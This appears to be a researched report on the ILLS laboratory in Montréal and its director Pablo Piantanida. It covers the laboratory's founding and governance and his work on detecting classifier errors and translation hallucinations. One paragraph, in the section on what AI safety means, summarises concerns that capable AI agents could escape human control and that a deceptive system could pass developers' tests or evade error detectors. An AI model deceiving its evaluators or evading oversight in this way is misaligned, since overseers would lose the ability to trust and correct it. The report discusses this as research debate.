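# Pablo Piantanida and the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS) in Montréal

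## How the laboratory was founded and how it is organised

The International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS) is an artificial intelligence laboratory in Montréal that French and Québec institutions run together. Six of them created it in 2022. The French founders were the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), Université Paris-Saclay and the engineering school CentraleSupélec, and the Montréal founders were McGill University, the engineering school École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) and the AI institute Mila. Researchers at ILLS work on machine learning, the kind of AI in which a program improves at a task by learning from data. Pablo Piantanida, an information theorist, has directed the laboratory since it opened.

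### The CNRS and its laboratories abroad

The CNRS, France's national public research organisation, has about 32,000 staff and 1,000 laboratories, according to the partner profiles in *Un laboratoire international d’intelligence artificielle voit le jour à Montréal*, CentraleSupélec's French press release on the founding of ILLS. Most of those laboratories are joint ventures with universities, engineering schools or other research bodies. The institutions responsible for a joint laboratory are called its *tutelles*, or supervising institutions.

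An International Research Laboratory (IRL) is the same kind of arrangement in another country. The CNRS's *International Research Laboratory (IRL)* (2023) defines it as scientists from a small number of French and foreign institutions working on a shared theme in one identified place, with all the foreign institutions from a single country. The scientists' presence there should be "significant and lasting". The CNRS fixes the duration at five years. *International cooperation tools* (2025), from the CNRS's mathematics institute, Insmi, adds that an IRL has the same legal framework as a joint research unit inside France, and that the CNRS supervises it together with one or more organisations in the host country. One foreign supervisor is therefore enough, even if several local institutions take part.

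The CNRS also has lighter formats, such as the International Research Project, which pays €10,000 to €15,000 a year for five years so that laboratories that already collaborate can exchange visits. *International cooperation*, a page from the CNRS's computer science institute, CNRS Informatics, ranks IRLs well above such projects and calls them "fully-fledged research units of the CNRS".

A fully fledged laboratory can be small. CNRS Informatics assigns about ten of its members a year to joint units abroad, for stays of six months to two years. Those ten are spread across all its foreign units, so each can probably expect only a handful of French computer scientists at a time, most of them on temporary stays.

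The dedicated funding is also modest. Under a general 2019 rule described in a French fact sheet (CNRS, 2020), an IRL receives €75,000 to €100,000 over its whole term, or €15,000 to €20,000 a year. The CNRS pays this in yearly instalments, which depend on the original project and on annual scientific and financial reports from the director and members. It adds resources where the partners create a dedicated unit, as they seem to have done for ILLS, which has its own number in the CNRS's list. The partners also pool their own resources, which may well be worth more than the CNRS grant.

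### From a letter of intent to a signing

In 2014, the CNRS and Québec's public research fund for science and technology, the Fonds de recherche du Québec – Nature et technologies, signed a letter of intent to support scientific cooperation between France and Québec. McGill University's *International lab dedicated to artificial intelligence kicks-off in Montreal* (2022) presents ILLS as one result of that letter. The link is loose, because the letter, as McGill describes it, was about cooperation in general, and the laboratory did not exist until eight years later.

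The first document specific to ILLS dates from November 2020. Section 7 of the Comité national de la recherche scientifique, an advisory body of researchers that reviews CNRS staff and laboratories, met by video that month and considered a proposal for an IRL called the "International Laboratory on Learning Systems". The minutes, Comité National de la Recherche Scientifique's *Compte Rendu de la session d’automne 2020 de la section 7* (2020), record in two sentences a "very favourable" opinion on creating the laboratory and another on Piantanida as its director. These opinions were only recommendations, and the laboratory did not yet exist.

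ILLS was formally created in January 2022. *ILLS International Laboratory on Learning Systems* (2023), its entry in RNSR, France's national directory of research units, lists Piantanida as director from 1 January and dates the laboratory's name and label, IRL 2020, to 13 January. The 2020 in the label is a serial number, not a year. *Fiche d'une structure*, the laboratory's entry in AuréHAL, the database behind the French open archive of research papers HAL, gives 1 January 2022 as the creation date.

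The CNRS opened an office in Ottawa early the same year. In April it announced two new laboratories in Québec, ILLS and the Quantum Frontiers Lab at the Université de Sherbrooke. CNRS (2022) traces the Sherbrooke laboratory to a joint research project that had run since 2017, but mentions no forerunner for ILLS.

McGill published news of the signing ceremony on 26 April 2022. The ceremony therefore came more than three months after the laboratory's administrative start. All six partners sent representatives, including the CNRS's chief executive, Antoine Petit. Québec's chief scientist and the French consul general also attended.

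The partners give different counts of the IRLs Canada already had. According to McGill's English version, the 2014 letter led to two in Québec, and there were three others elsewhere in Canada. In CentraleSupélec's French version, two new laboratories joined three that already existed in Québec, while the CNRS counted four earlier ones in the whole country. The two French counts are compatible, so the English sentence looks like a translation error.

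### What each partner brings

Université Paris-Saclay made the most concrete promises. Michel Guidal, a deputy vice-president for research there, committed the university to sending researchers to Montréal, receiving Canadian colleagues and master's interns in France, and funding doctoral theses. He gave no numbers for any of these. The university had nearly 1,000 AI researchers and technical staff in about forty laboratories.

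ÉTS provides the laboratory's premises. In ÉTS's *International lab dedicated to artificial intelligence kicks-off in Montreal*, its director of research and partnerships, Christian Casanova, welcomed ILLS "within its establishment". Registry addresses support this. The French directory lists the laboratory at 1100 rue Notre-Dame Ouest under the heading "Université McGill", but AuréHAL gives that address for ÉTS and places McGill on rue Sherbrooke.

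The CNRS provides the IRL format and whatever funding and postings come with it. It also provided the director, who was working at L2S, a CNRS joint laboratory near Paris, when the committee gave its opinion.

The contributions of the other three are less clear. McGill mentioned opportunities for its researchers and students, and the directory lists a McGill email address as the laboratory's contact, which suggests that McGill handles at least some of the administration. CentraleSupélec said it expected to use the research in its teaching. Mila, a non-profit institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, mentioned its some 900 machine learning researchers in its announcement and said it was proud to take part, but did not mention posts, money or space. Its researchers may still be the most useful contribution from any partner, since a machine learning laboratory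 in Montréal needs local collaborators. That depends on how many of them actually work with ILLS, which Mila did not say.

### Who formally answers for it

The April 2022 announcement lists six partners on equal terms. The French directory's record, updated on 30 November 2023, lists four supervising institutions: the CNRS, McGill, Paris-Saclay and CentraleSupélec. It omits ÉTS and Mila. AuréHAL lists five partners, without Mila. The 2020 committee minutes also list five, but omit CentraleSupélec. ROR's *International Laboratory on Learning Systems* (2024), an entry in an international registry of research organisations, lists all six as "parent organizations".

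| Record | CNRS | McGill | Paris-Saclay | CentraleSupélec | ÉTS | Mila |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comité National de la Recherche Scientifique, November 2020 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| McGill University, April 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RNSR, November 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| AuréHAL, undated | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ROR, December 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

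The difference may be real. In that case, the four institutions in the directory would be formally responsible for ILLS, including its direction and any renewal, while ÉTS would be the host and Mila a scientific partner. This is an inference, but it fits the IRL format, which requires only one foreign supervisor, a role McGill fills. It also fits what Guidal and Casanova said: Guidal spoke explicitly of Paris-Saclay taking on joint supervision, whereas Casanova spoke of ÉTS as a host.

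The other explanation is that the directory entry was filled in carelessly. It puts McGill's name on ÉTS's address and leaves the website and research themes blank, so whoever filled it in may also have left out two Canadian partners. All six partners were present at the signing, which supports this explanation. ROR's list is weaker evidence, because "parent" is a looser label than *tutelle*.

The first explanation seems more likely for Mila, which is missing from two of the three registries, than for ÉTS, which is missing from only one. The agreement between the partners would settle the question. The answer matters most if something goes wrong or the term runs out, because the supervising institutions would have to act.

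### Why the founders wanted it

In the announcement, the partners mainly argued that AI had made great strides but researchers still needed new theoretical knowledge to understand what the technology can do and how it produces its results. They set out five research themes, from the fundamentals of AI to applications in computer vision and signal processing.

Safety is a second reason, although the English announcement that McGill, ÉTS and Mila published does not mention it. CentraleSupélec's French version adds the aim of making the use of machine learning algorithms safer (*sécuriser*), and the CNRS's English account speaks of mathematical tools to improve these algorithms and "make their use more secure". Safety was therefore part of the plan from the beginning, at least on the French side. None of the texts explains what safer use would involve.

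McGill put Montréal's AI workforce at an estimated 27,000 and its students in AI-related programmes at over 14,000. The CNRS said the city ranked first among 20 large Canadian and US cities for the quality of its AI industry, though it did not name the ranking. These figures are a fair reason to put a laboratory in Montréal, but they describe the city before ILLS started and are not evidence about the laboratory's work. The partners set no targets for staff, doctoral students or publications that anyone could check five years later.

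CentraleSupélec reported that an ILLS team later won funding for a project on AI models of breast cancer cells, in the second call of a France–Québec programme on AI in health. The money came from two outside funders, Québec's health research fund and France's Health Data Hub. The award is a good sign, though the funders assessed one proposal rather than the whole laboratory.

### The end of the first term

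A five-year term starting on 1 January 2022 ends on 31 December 2026, or in spring 2027 if the partners count from the April signing, so either way a decision is due about now.

IRLs are often renewed. Comité National de la Recherche Scientifique's *Procès-Verbal de la session de Printemps 2022 de la section 7* (2022) records that the same Section 7 backed new terms for two other IRLs in spring 2022, one in India and one linking France and the United States. Imperial College London and the CNRS agreed to extend their joint mathematics laboratory for another five years, according to Science Business' *Imperial and CNRS strengthen UK France science*. The nanotechnology IRL at Sherbrooke, closer to Montréal, opened in 2012 and was still running in 2025, well past a single term.

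Searches found neither a renewal decision nor an evaluation for ILLS, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Section 7's opinion on creating the laboratory came more than a year before the start date and took up two sentences in its minutes, so an opinion on renewal could easily be in the minutes of 2025 or 2026, unannounced. The CNRS's more recent public statements do not help much. In an interview after August 2025, the head of its Ottawa office discussed cooperation across Canada without mentioning ILLS, and the page (CNRS, 2025) gives the number of IRLs in the country as seven but does not list them all.

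People outside the laboratory seem to expect it to continue. A delegation from LAMIH, a CNRS joint laboratory in Valenciennes, visited Montréal and discussed future collaboration with ILLS, according to UPHF's *LAMIH mission to Montreal*. The page is undated, still lists Piantanida as director, and does not mention a new term.

The size of ILLS is just as hard to establish, because neither the partners' announcements nor the registry entries give a budget or a staff count. If the CNRS applied its general rule, the laboratory should have submitted a scientific and financial report every year, and those reports would be the most likely source for both figures.

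## Piantanida as director and the laboratory's research programme

Pablo Piantanida came to AI from telecommunications. He took his first two degrees at the University of Buenos Aires in 2003 and a doctorate at Université Paris-Sud, in Orsay, in 2007. That October he joined the telecommunications department of Supélec, an engineering school that later became part of CentraleSupélec, according to his web page, *Pablo Piantanida*. CentraleSupélec's *Juan-Pablo Piantanida* describes the post as an associate professorship in network information theory, which studies how much information several senders and receivers can exchange over shared links.

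Much of his early research was about the limits of communication, such as how far separate devices can compress what each observes. He also worked on security and privacy, including how to generate secret keys. In 2019 he co-chaired the IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory, the field's main annual conference.

Piantanida moved gradually towards machine learning. By 2016 he was giving talks on its links with information theory, and from 2018 to 2019 he was a visiting researcher at Mila, where he taught a short course on information theory and deep learning. In the same period he spoke at ÉTS to an audience of more than 450. He therefore knew at least two of the future Montréal partners well before the CNRS's advisory committee considered the laboratory in November 2020.

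Piantanida has been director since 1 January 2022, but it is unclear whether the laboratory was his idea. McGill University's founding announcement quotes five officials and lists eight people at the signing, and he is in neither group. Such announcements usually quote the heads of institutions, so his absence is weak evidence either way.

### Why an information theorist asks when to trust a prediction

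Information theory began with Claude Shannon's work on noisy communication in 1948. A sender encodes a message, noise corrupts the signal, and a receiver has to guess the message from what arrives. Shannon asked how fast the sender can transmit while keeping the probability of a wrong guess as low as desired. The limit is the channel's capacity:

C = max I(X;Y)

Here X is the channel's input and Y is its output. Their mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the input. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the input. Reliable communication is possible at rates below this maximum but not above it.

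A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has a similar task to the receiver. It takes an input such as a medical scan and has to guess a fact it cannot observe, such as whether the patient has a disease. Piantanida (2022) moves from Shannon's problem to this one in *Information-Theoretic Methods in Data Sciences*, slides for a talk less than four weeks into his directorship. He describes learning as data compression, because a learner has to separate the regularities in its data from the noise.

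Shannon also provided a measure of uncertainty, called entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, where less likely outcomes are more surprising. If a classifier gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.16 bits. If it gives them 40%, 35% and 25%, the entropy is about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options, and a doctor would have good reason to check the classifier's answer.

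These probabilities are the model's own estimates, and they can be badly wrong. An engineer who builds a communication system designs the code and can measure the channel, but a learning system isn't given the true probabilities of the world, so its entropy can be low when its answer is false. In his abstract for a December 2021 seminar at a French technology research institute, Piantanida described deep learning models as "bad at signalling failure" (IRT SystemX, 2021). One of the 2022 slides illustrates this with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs that researchers have corrupted to different degrees. As the corruption increases, models' accuracy and uncertainty estimates both get worse, which produces overconfident mistakes.

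In the abstract for the 2022 talk, Piantanida wrote of a "pressing need" to understand when people should trust a model's predictions. The slides give a rule for medicine, which is to accept the prediction if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the case to a human. For self-driving cars, they list changes that could make what a model learned in training less reliable, such as darkness, bad weather, road works or a move from the city to the suburbs.

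It is less certain that information theory is the right tool for all this. In the same slides, Piantanida asks whether information measures are fundamental to learning problems at all, then predicts that studying such questions will be central to future methods. That prediction was speculative, since Shannon's success with communication does not guarantee that information theory will succeed with learning.

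### The programme in three documents

The 2022 announcement set out five themes:

- fundamental aspects of AI
- sequential machine learning, in which a system learns in real time as data arrive
- robust autonomous systems
- natural language and speech processing
- applications to computer vision, signals and information processing

The list is broad enough that most machine learning researchers in Montréal could fit their work into it. Only the third theme is directly about reliability. The French partners say they aim to make the use of learning algorithms more secure, which gives the list some direction but doesn't specify a method.

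A project called "Making AI ready for safety-critical applications" was much more specific. The description from Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research placements and partnerships, dates from before the laboratory opened and refers to the "incoming" ILLS. The team was to have six supervisors, three doctoral students and one postdoctoral fellow, all of them members or visitors of the laboratory. They had three questions:

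1. How can one detect errors in image segmentation algorithms? Segmentation means assigning each part of an image to a category, for example to outline a tumour.
2. How can a system learn more with less data?
3. How can one quantify how much information trained software leaks?

The expected results were ways to prevent errors in autonomous cars and medical imaging, learn from little information, and audit the privacy risks of algorithms. Mitacs names three researchers, Éric Granger, Ismail Ben Ayed and Jose Dolz, but not Piantanida. He may still have been involved, since all three have since published with him, and the description and his own web page contain almost the same sentence about "rigorous techniques" for "building safe and trustworthy AI systems".

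The third document, Mila's current profile *Pablo Piantanida*, describes one researcher's interests, so it is only a rough guide to the whole laboratory's current work. According to the profile, Piantanida studies how an AI system should decide what information to acquire, which evidence to trust, when to communicate and when to defer. The profile groups his research into three areas: learning, representation and reasoning; uncertainty, evaluation and reliability; and collaborative and agentic intelligence, meaning systems that act with some independence or work together. In all three, he asks when more data, computation or interaction improves a decision enough to be worthwhile.

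Mila's *Pablo Piantanida* exists in a differently worded version, which helps show what changed. That version is probably older, since its publication list lacks several of the newest papers. The table covers the stated topics and descriptions, not the papers listed below them.

| Topic | McGill University, 2022 | Mitacs | Mila, apparently older | Mila, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | autonomous systems | segmentation errors | yes | yes |
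| Learning from little data | no | yes | no | cost of extra data |
| Privacy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairness | no | no | yes | no |
| Language | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Computer vision | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Auditing | no | privacy risks | no | yes |
| Multi-agent systems | no | no | no | yes |

Reliability is a recurring theme in Piantanida's research. *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction Diversity* (Piantanida, 2024), dated January 2024, continues his work on detecting a classifier's mistakes, now under the ILLS name. The focus on segmentation seems to have faded, however, since none of the recent papers on his Mila profiles is about segmentation errors.

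Piantanida continued to work on learning from little data with BayesAdapter, which he developed with Dolz and others. It adapts CLIP, a model that connects images with text, to a new task from a few examples. According to the abstract on the older Mila profile, the existing adapters that classified best were not always the best at estimating their own uncertainty. BayesAdapter estimates a probability distribution over possible settings instead of choosing a single one, and the team reports good uncertainty estimates as a result. Hospitals need such estimates to tell when a method has learned too little to be reliable.

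Multi-agent systems are the clearest addition, though they also connect to Piantanida's earlier field, information theory. Information theorists have long studied how separate devices reach a decision when each has only part of the evidence and communication is limited. One of his recent papers, *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, applies similar mathematics to conversation. It models two agents with private information who talk over several turns. They choose what to say by optimising a quantity adapted from rate-distortion theory, the part of Shannon's work on how far one can compress data for a given level of error. The researchers tested the model on reference games and on doctor–patient dialogues built from templates, which are much tidier than real consultations.

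The laboratory's original research programme included auditing only for privacy. Piantanida now also studies how to audit AI systems in general when the auditor can run only a limited number of tests, and he has co-written a proposal for auditing language models.

### What "AI safety" means in this programme

The 2022 slides have a section called "Critical Problems in Safety AI". The contributions that follow deal with misclassification, inputs unlike the training data, and robustness, which means keeping predictions stable when someone tampers with the input or conditions change. The programme also covers privacy and fairness. In all these areas, researchers can usually define a failure and measure how often or how badly it happens. "Trustworthy AI" in this programme therefore has a fairly modest meaning, which is that people have enough evidence about a system's errors and limits to decide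 when to use it.

The privacy research includes work on membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This could reveal, for instance, that a person took part in a medical study. Quantising a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, can change how much it leaks. Security against the strongest possible attack seems very hard to compute. *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, a paper listed by Mila, proposes an indicator that researchers can estimate from data instead, and uses it to rank different quantisations. The tests include real data from drug discovery. The indicator comes from an asymptotic analysis, so it should be more dependable for large datasets than for small ones.

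Two other papers deal with "unlearning", making a trained classifier forget a category, perhaps for legal reasons. In the first, Piantanida, Mohammadhadi Shateri and others showed how to do this without the original data. They fed random points into the network's internal representation, had the network label them, and used them to retrain it. Across four network designs and three image datasets, existing unlearning methods worked nearly as well with these points as with the original data.

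The second paper, *Source-Free Class Relearning*, is a useful check on the first. A classifier may stop predicting a category because the boundary in its final layer has moved, while the earlier layers still represent the category much as before. Piantanida, Shateri, Zahra Dehghani and others therefore try to restore the category. They again generate artificial points, and those the model classifies confidently serve as examples of the other categories. They relabel uncertain points near a boundary as the forgotten category and update only the final layer. If the model recognises the category again and still does well on the rest, the forgetting was superficial. Low accuracy on a forgotten category is thus poor evidence that the information has gone.

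Piantanida still works on fairness, though he no longer mentions it when describing his interests. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, whose authors include Georg Pichler and Marco Romanelli, defines a group's happiness as the benefit it gets from a system's decisions. The fairest adjustment of those decisions is then the solution to a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. But someone still has to decide how much each outcome is worth to each group, which is where many disputes about fairness start.

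Some researchers at Mila mean something quite different by AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worry that people could lose control of highly capable AI agents that pursue their own goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One argument for focusing on this risk is that a loss of control might be irreversible, leaving developers no chance to learn from the first failure, and that a deceptive system could pass their tests. Piantanida's focus has the advantage that hospitals and companies already use models that make ordinary mistakes, and researchers can check whether a method catches them. The two approaches partly overlap, since Bengio's proposal needs a system that represents its own uncertainty honestly. But success on a medical classifier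 does not show that an error detector would work on an agent trying to avoid detection, and ILLS does not claim this in its founding documents.

### The director's work on record

Supervision is the best-documented part of Piantanida's work in Montréal. Mila's current English profile of him lists eight students and collaborators: two doctoral students at McGill; a doctoral student, two master's students and a postdoctoral researcher at ÉTS; a doctoral student at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL; and a collaborating researcher at Sorbonne Université. The French version lists ten, including a third doctoral student at McGill and one at Paris-Saclay. The McGill students all have someone else as principal supervisor, which fits his position there as an adjunct professor. His main post is still a full professorship at CentraleSupélec and Paris-Saclay, but his web page gives office addresses at ÉTS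 and Mila.

The partners promised this kind of exchange in 2022, when CNRS said the laboratory would help students and researchers move between France and Canada. The lists do not show who pays for the positions, or whether the Paris-Saclay student's thesis is one of those the university offered to fund. They also cover only people who work with Piantanida, and other ILLS members may have their own students.

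As director of ILLS, Piantanida met LAMIH's director, Laurent Dubar, when the LAMIH delegation came to Montréal, and UPHF published a photograph of them together. The visit included a workshop on AI in rehabilitation, with uses such as assessing a patient's risk of falling. This topic could suit joint work on reliable predictions, but UPHF does not mention an agreed project with ILLS.

Piantanida has said little in public about AI policy. He gave an interview to the French business channel BFM Business in June 2025, during the VivaTech trade fair, but its advertised subject was Canadian technology. Searches found no open letter signed by him and no statement by him on AI legislation or the risk of losing control of AI. The nearest thing to a policy position is the proposal on auditing language models, which he wrote with other researchers and which does not represent the laboratory's position.

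## Detecting when a model's answer is wrong

A classifier's answer is usually the category with the highest probability. Misclassification detection is the problem of deciding whether to accept that answer without knowing the right one. The usual approach is to compute an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and apply a threshold rule like the one in Piantanida's 2022 slides. The Mitacs project addressed this problem in image segmentation, but Piantanida was working on it before ILLS opened.

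The simplest error score is one minus the classifier's top probability. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, no other score could predict errors better, because an answer with a probability of 90% would be wrong 10% of the time. In practice, the probabilities are often inaccurate. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classifier's top probability averaged 98.1% on 1,000 images, but its accuracy was 92.4%.

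Researchers often compare uncertainty scores by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. A more concrete measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that a user would have to reject to catch, for example, 95% of the wrong ones.

### DOCTOR

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed a score that uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest. It starts from the sum of their squares:

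g = Σ p(y)²

If someone drew two labels at random according to the classifier's probabilities, g would be the chance that they match. DOCTOR rejects the answer if (1 − g)/g is above a threshold. Here are two outputs with the same top probability:

| Output | Probabilities | g | (1 − g)/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.455 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.67 |

With a threshold of 1.5, DOCTOR accepts A and rejects B, while a rule based on the top probability treats them alike. This may not be an improvement. If the probabilities were accurate, both answers would be wrong half the time and there would be no reason to prefer A. DOCTOR can therefore help only when the probabilities are inaccurate and the smaller ones give some information about whether an answer is wrong.

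The theory behind the score begins with an ideal detector that knows each input's true probability of error, Pe, and rejects when Pe/(1 − Pe) is too high. Nobody knows Pe in practice, so Granese and colleagues derived bounds on it:

1 − √g − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ 1 − g + Δ

The term Δ grows as the classifier's probabilities move away from the true ones. If Δ is zero, the bounds for output A are about 0.33 and 0.55. Users most need a detector when a classifier is badly overconfident, but the guarantee is weakest in that case because Δ is large.

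The team tested DOCTOR on four image datasets and three text datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, catching 95% of the errors meant rejecting 17.9% of the right answers, compared with 18.2% when using the top probability. On the other three image datasets, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other. DOCTOR did better when the team shifted each image slightly in the direction that raises the score and then recalculated the score. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the share of right answers rejected to 13.9%. But shifting the images requires access to the network's gradients, which a company that sells only the model's answers would not provide.

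The gains on text look much larger, but the comparison is doubtful. On Amazon fashion reviews, the false-alarm rate was 27.1% for DOCTOR and 50.1% for the top probability. A variant of DOCTOR that uses only the top probability had a rate of 26.3%. This variant ranks answers in exactly the same order as the top probability itself, so these two methods would have had equal rates if the team had tried every possible threshold. The gap probably comes from the range of thresholds, which Granese and colleagues acknowledge can affect the results.

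Users also struggle to choose a threshold, because they need labelled examples to know how many errors it will let through. The team called this the most important obstacle. DOCTOR is not ILLS research, because it dates from June 2021, about half a year before the laboratory opened, and Piantanida's listed affiliation was L2S.

### Learning which categories get mixed up

DOCTOR treats all pairs of categories alike, but a classifier is much more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a truck. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, therefore gave each pair its own weight in a score called Rel-U:

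s = Σ d(i,j) p(i) p(j)

The weight d(i,j) is zero when i and j are the same category. If all the other weights are 1, s equals 1 − g, which ranks answers as DOCTOR does. Rel-U learns the weights from examples of right and wrong answers. A pair gets a high weight if both its categories tend to have substantial probabilities when the classifier is wrong, but not when it is right. Suppose the first two probabilities in outputs A and B are for cat and dog, and only that pair has a weight of 1. Then A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.25, which reverses DOCTOR's order.

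In one test on CIFAR-10, a user who accepted 95% of the right answers would also have accepted 18.3% of the wrong ones with Rel-U, 21.5% with DOCTOR and 32.7% with the top probability. These are rates of missed errors, so they are not comparable with the false-alarm rates above. Rel-U had the best result in 11 of 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. In one of the others, it did far worse than DOCTOR (37.6% against 24.5%).

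On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, Rel-U missed 51.7% of errors and DOCTOR missed 76.0%. The team then calibrated the classifier, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right. DOCTOR's figure fell to 55.4%, while Rel-U's rose slightly to 53.0%. This suggests that most of the gap was due to the classifier's overconfidence, which a one-parameter correction can largely fix. Rel-U also needs hundreds or thousands of labelled answers. Piantanida listed ILLS and Mila as his affiliations on this paper, and the other three researchers were at institutions in France, New York and Vienna.

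More recent work suggests that the top probability is hard to improve on. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists DOCTOR among the standard baselines and cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate methods rarely outperformed such baselines. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), two scores designed to spot unfamiliar inputs did worse at detecting ordinary mistakes. In the *ShiftGuard* experiments, the top probability and entropy ranked errors almost identically, and adding a measure of distance from known examples made detection worse.

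The confusions that Rel-U exploits are still common. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, its two most frequent mistakes. Learning from such patterns is still reasonable, at least for users who already have labelled errors.

### Translations that ignore the original

A translation system can produce fluent English that has little to do with the German original. Output that the input or the facts do not support is called a hallucination. A translation system does not choose its output from a short list of categories, so the methods above do not apply directly.

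In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination inside the translation model. For each word it produces, the model gives every word of the source text a cross-attention weight, which controls how much that source word influences the output. When the model hallucinates, it often puts most of the weight on a few irrelevant items, such as a full stop. The researchers averaged the weights over the whole translation to get one distribution over the source words, and measured in two ways how unusual that distribution was.

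One measure is the distance between the weights on the original's words and a uniform distribution, in which every word has equal weight. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. For a four-word sentence, weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give a distance of 0.6, while weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.1.

The other measure compares the distribution with those of good translations of similar length, using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. The score is the average distance to the four closest of up to 1,000 reference translations. The combined detector uses the distance from uniform if that is extreme, and otherwise the comparison with good translations.

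The main test used 3,415 German–English translations in which people had marked the hallucinations. Unlike in many earlier studies, the system had produced these hallucinations without researchers tampering with the input. The combined detector had an AUROC of 87.2%. The best earlier method that used only the translation model, which relied on the probability the model assigned to its own translation, had 83.4%. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences in different languages, had 91.7%.

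The table shows the false-alarm rate when each method catches 90% of the hallucinations.

| Type of hallucination | Combined detector | Translation's own probability | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the original | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeats words or phrases | 41.4% | 73.0% | 50.3% |
| Strongly but not fully detached | 64.6% | 65.4% | 28.9% |
| All types | 47.6% | 59.0% | 26.9% |

The detector mainly improved on catching repetition. Translations with no connection to the original were already easy to catch, and partly detached ones remained very hard. Its overall false-alarm rate of 47.6% is too high for a service where a person has to check every warning. Piantanida is the only one of the four researchers who listed ILLS as an affiliation.

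Two translation studies from 2026 use separate models for detection, as LaBSE's lead in 2022 would suggest. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) uses LaBSE for Sinhala–English translation and warns against trusting a translation's own probability for languages with little training data, because a model can produce a very probable English sentence that barely depends on the Sinhala. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) uses a model trained to rate translations on about 850,000 sentence pairs, then trained further on artificial hallucinations. The attention method still needs no second model when it runs, but it is no longer the obvious choice if accuracy matters most.

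### Scoring the answer and the uncertainty together

Researchers usually grade a system's answers by accuracy and its uncertainty scores by AUROC or a similar measure. In *ECUASₙ*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach can mislead when two systems give different answers. AUROC measures how well a score separates a system's own right answers from its own wrong ones, so the two systems' AUROCs are based on different sets of right and wrong answers. One system may have a higher AUROC only because its mistakes are easier to spot.

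A popular alternative, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), summarizes the error rate among accepted answers as the acceptance threshold changes. It evaluates both the answers and the uncertainty scores, but uses only the ranking of the scores. If a system halved all its stated probabilities of error, its AURC would stay the same, even though a doctor who relied on those probabilities would accept too many wrong answers.

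ECUAS, short for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems", starts from the user's decision. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right one costs nothing, and rejecting an answer costs γ. If u is the probability that the answer is wrong, the user should accept when u is at most γ. But γ varies from user to user, so ECUAS combines the costs for all values of γ, with weights that depend on a parameter n. When there are very many possible answers, the cost of one answer is:

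- for n = 0: u − E ln u
- for n > 0: uⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/n)(1 − uⁿ)E

E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. ECUAS is the average cost over the test set, so lower is better. With n = 0, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence costs about 4.6, and one given with 60% confidence costs about 1.3. With n = 1, the costs are about 2.0 and 1.4. As n grows, the metric approaches the ordinary error rate. The team recommends n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm.

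ECUAS is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system can't lower its expected cost by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Under the same theory, the ideal score is one minus the top probability when all errors have the same cost. By this standard, DOCTOR's ratio is at best an intermediate step. A value of 1.67 can help rank answers, but it isn't a probability of error and must be converted into one before it can be compared with γ.

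The main experimental result is that the choice of metric can change which system looks best. The researchers gave language models 455 trivia questions and checked the answers by hand because they found that automatic marking was often wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they compared asking the model to state its confidence with using the probability of the text it generated. Stated confidence came with slightly fewer wrong answers, 10.8% against 11.9%, and the AURC was almost the same for both methods. But with n = 0, text probability had a much better ECUAS, 0.27 against 0.46 for stated confidence.

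In another test, a GPT-2 model that sorts news stories did respectably on a standard measure of its probabilities, but no better on ECUAS than a system that always reports how common each category is. Calibration improved the model's score by about 29%.

Choosing n still requires judgement. On CIFAR-10, a small network beat a much larger, overconfident one with n = 0 and lost to it with n = 1. Estienne and colleagues also say that ECUAS may not suit users who set their threshold by trial and error and do not need real probabilities. People would normally use DOCTOR in this way. Both Estienne and Piantanida list ILLS as an affiliation, so this paper is somewhat more clearly the laboratory's work than the two from 2022 and 2023.

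### What hallucination detectors respond to

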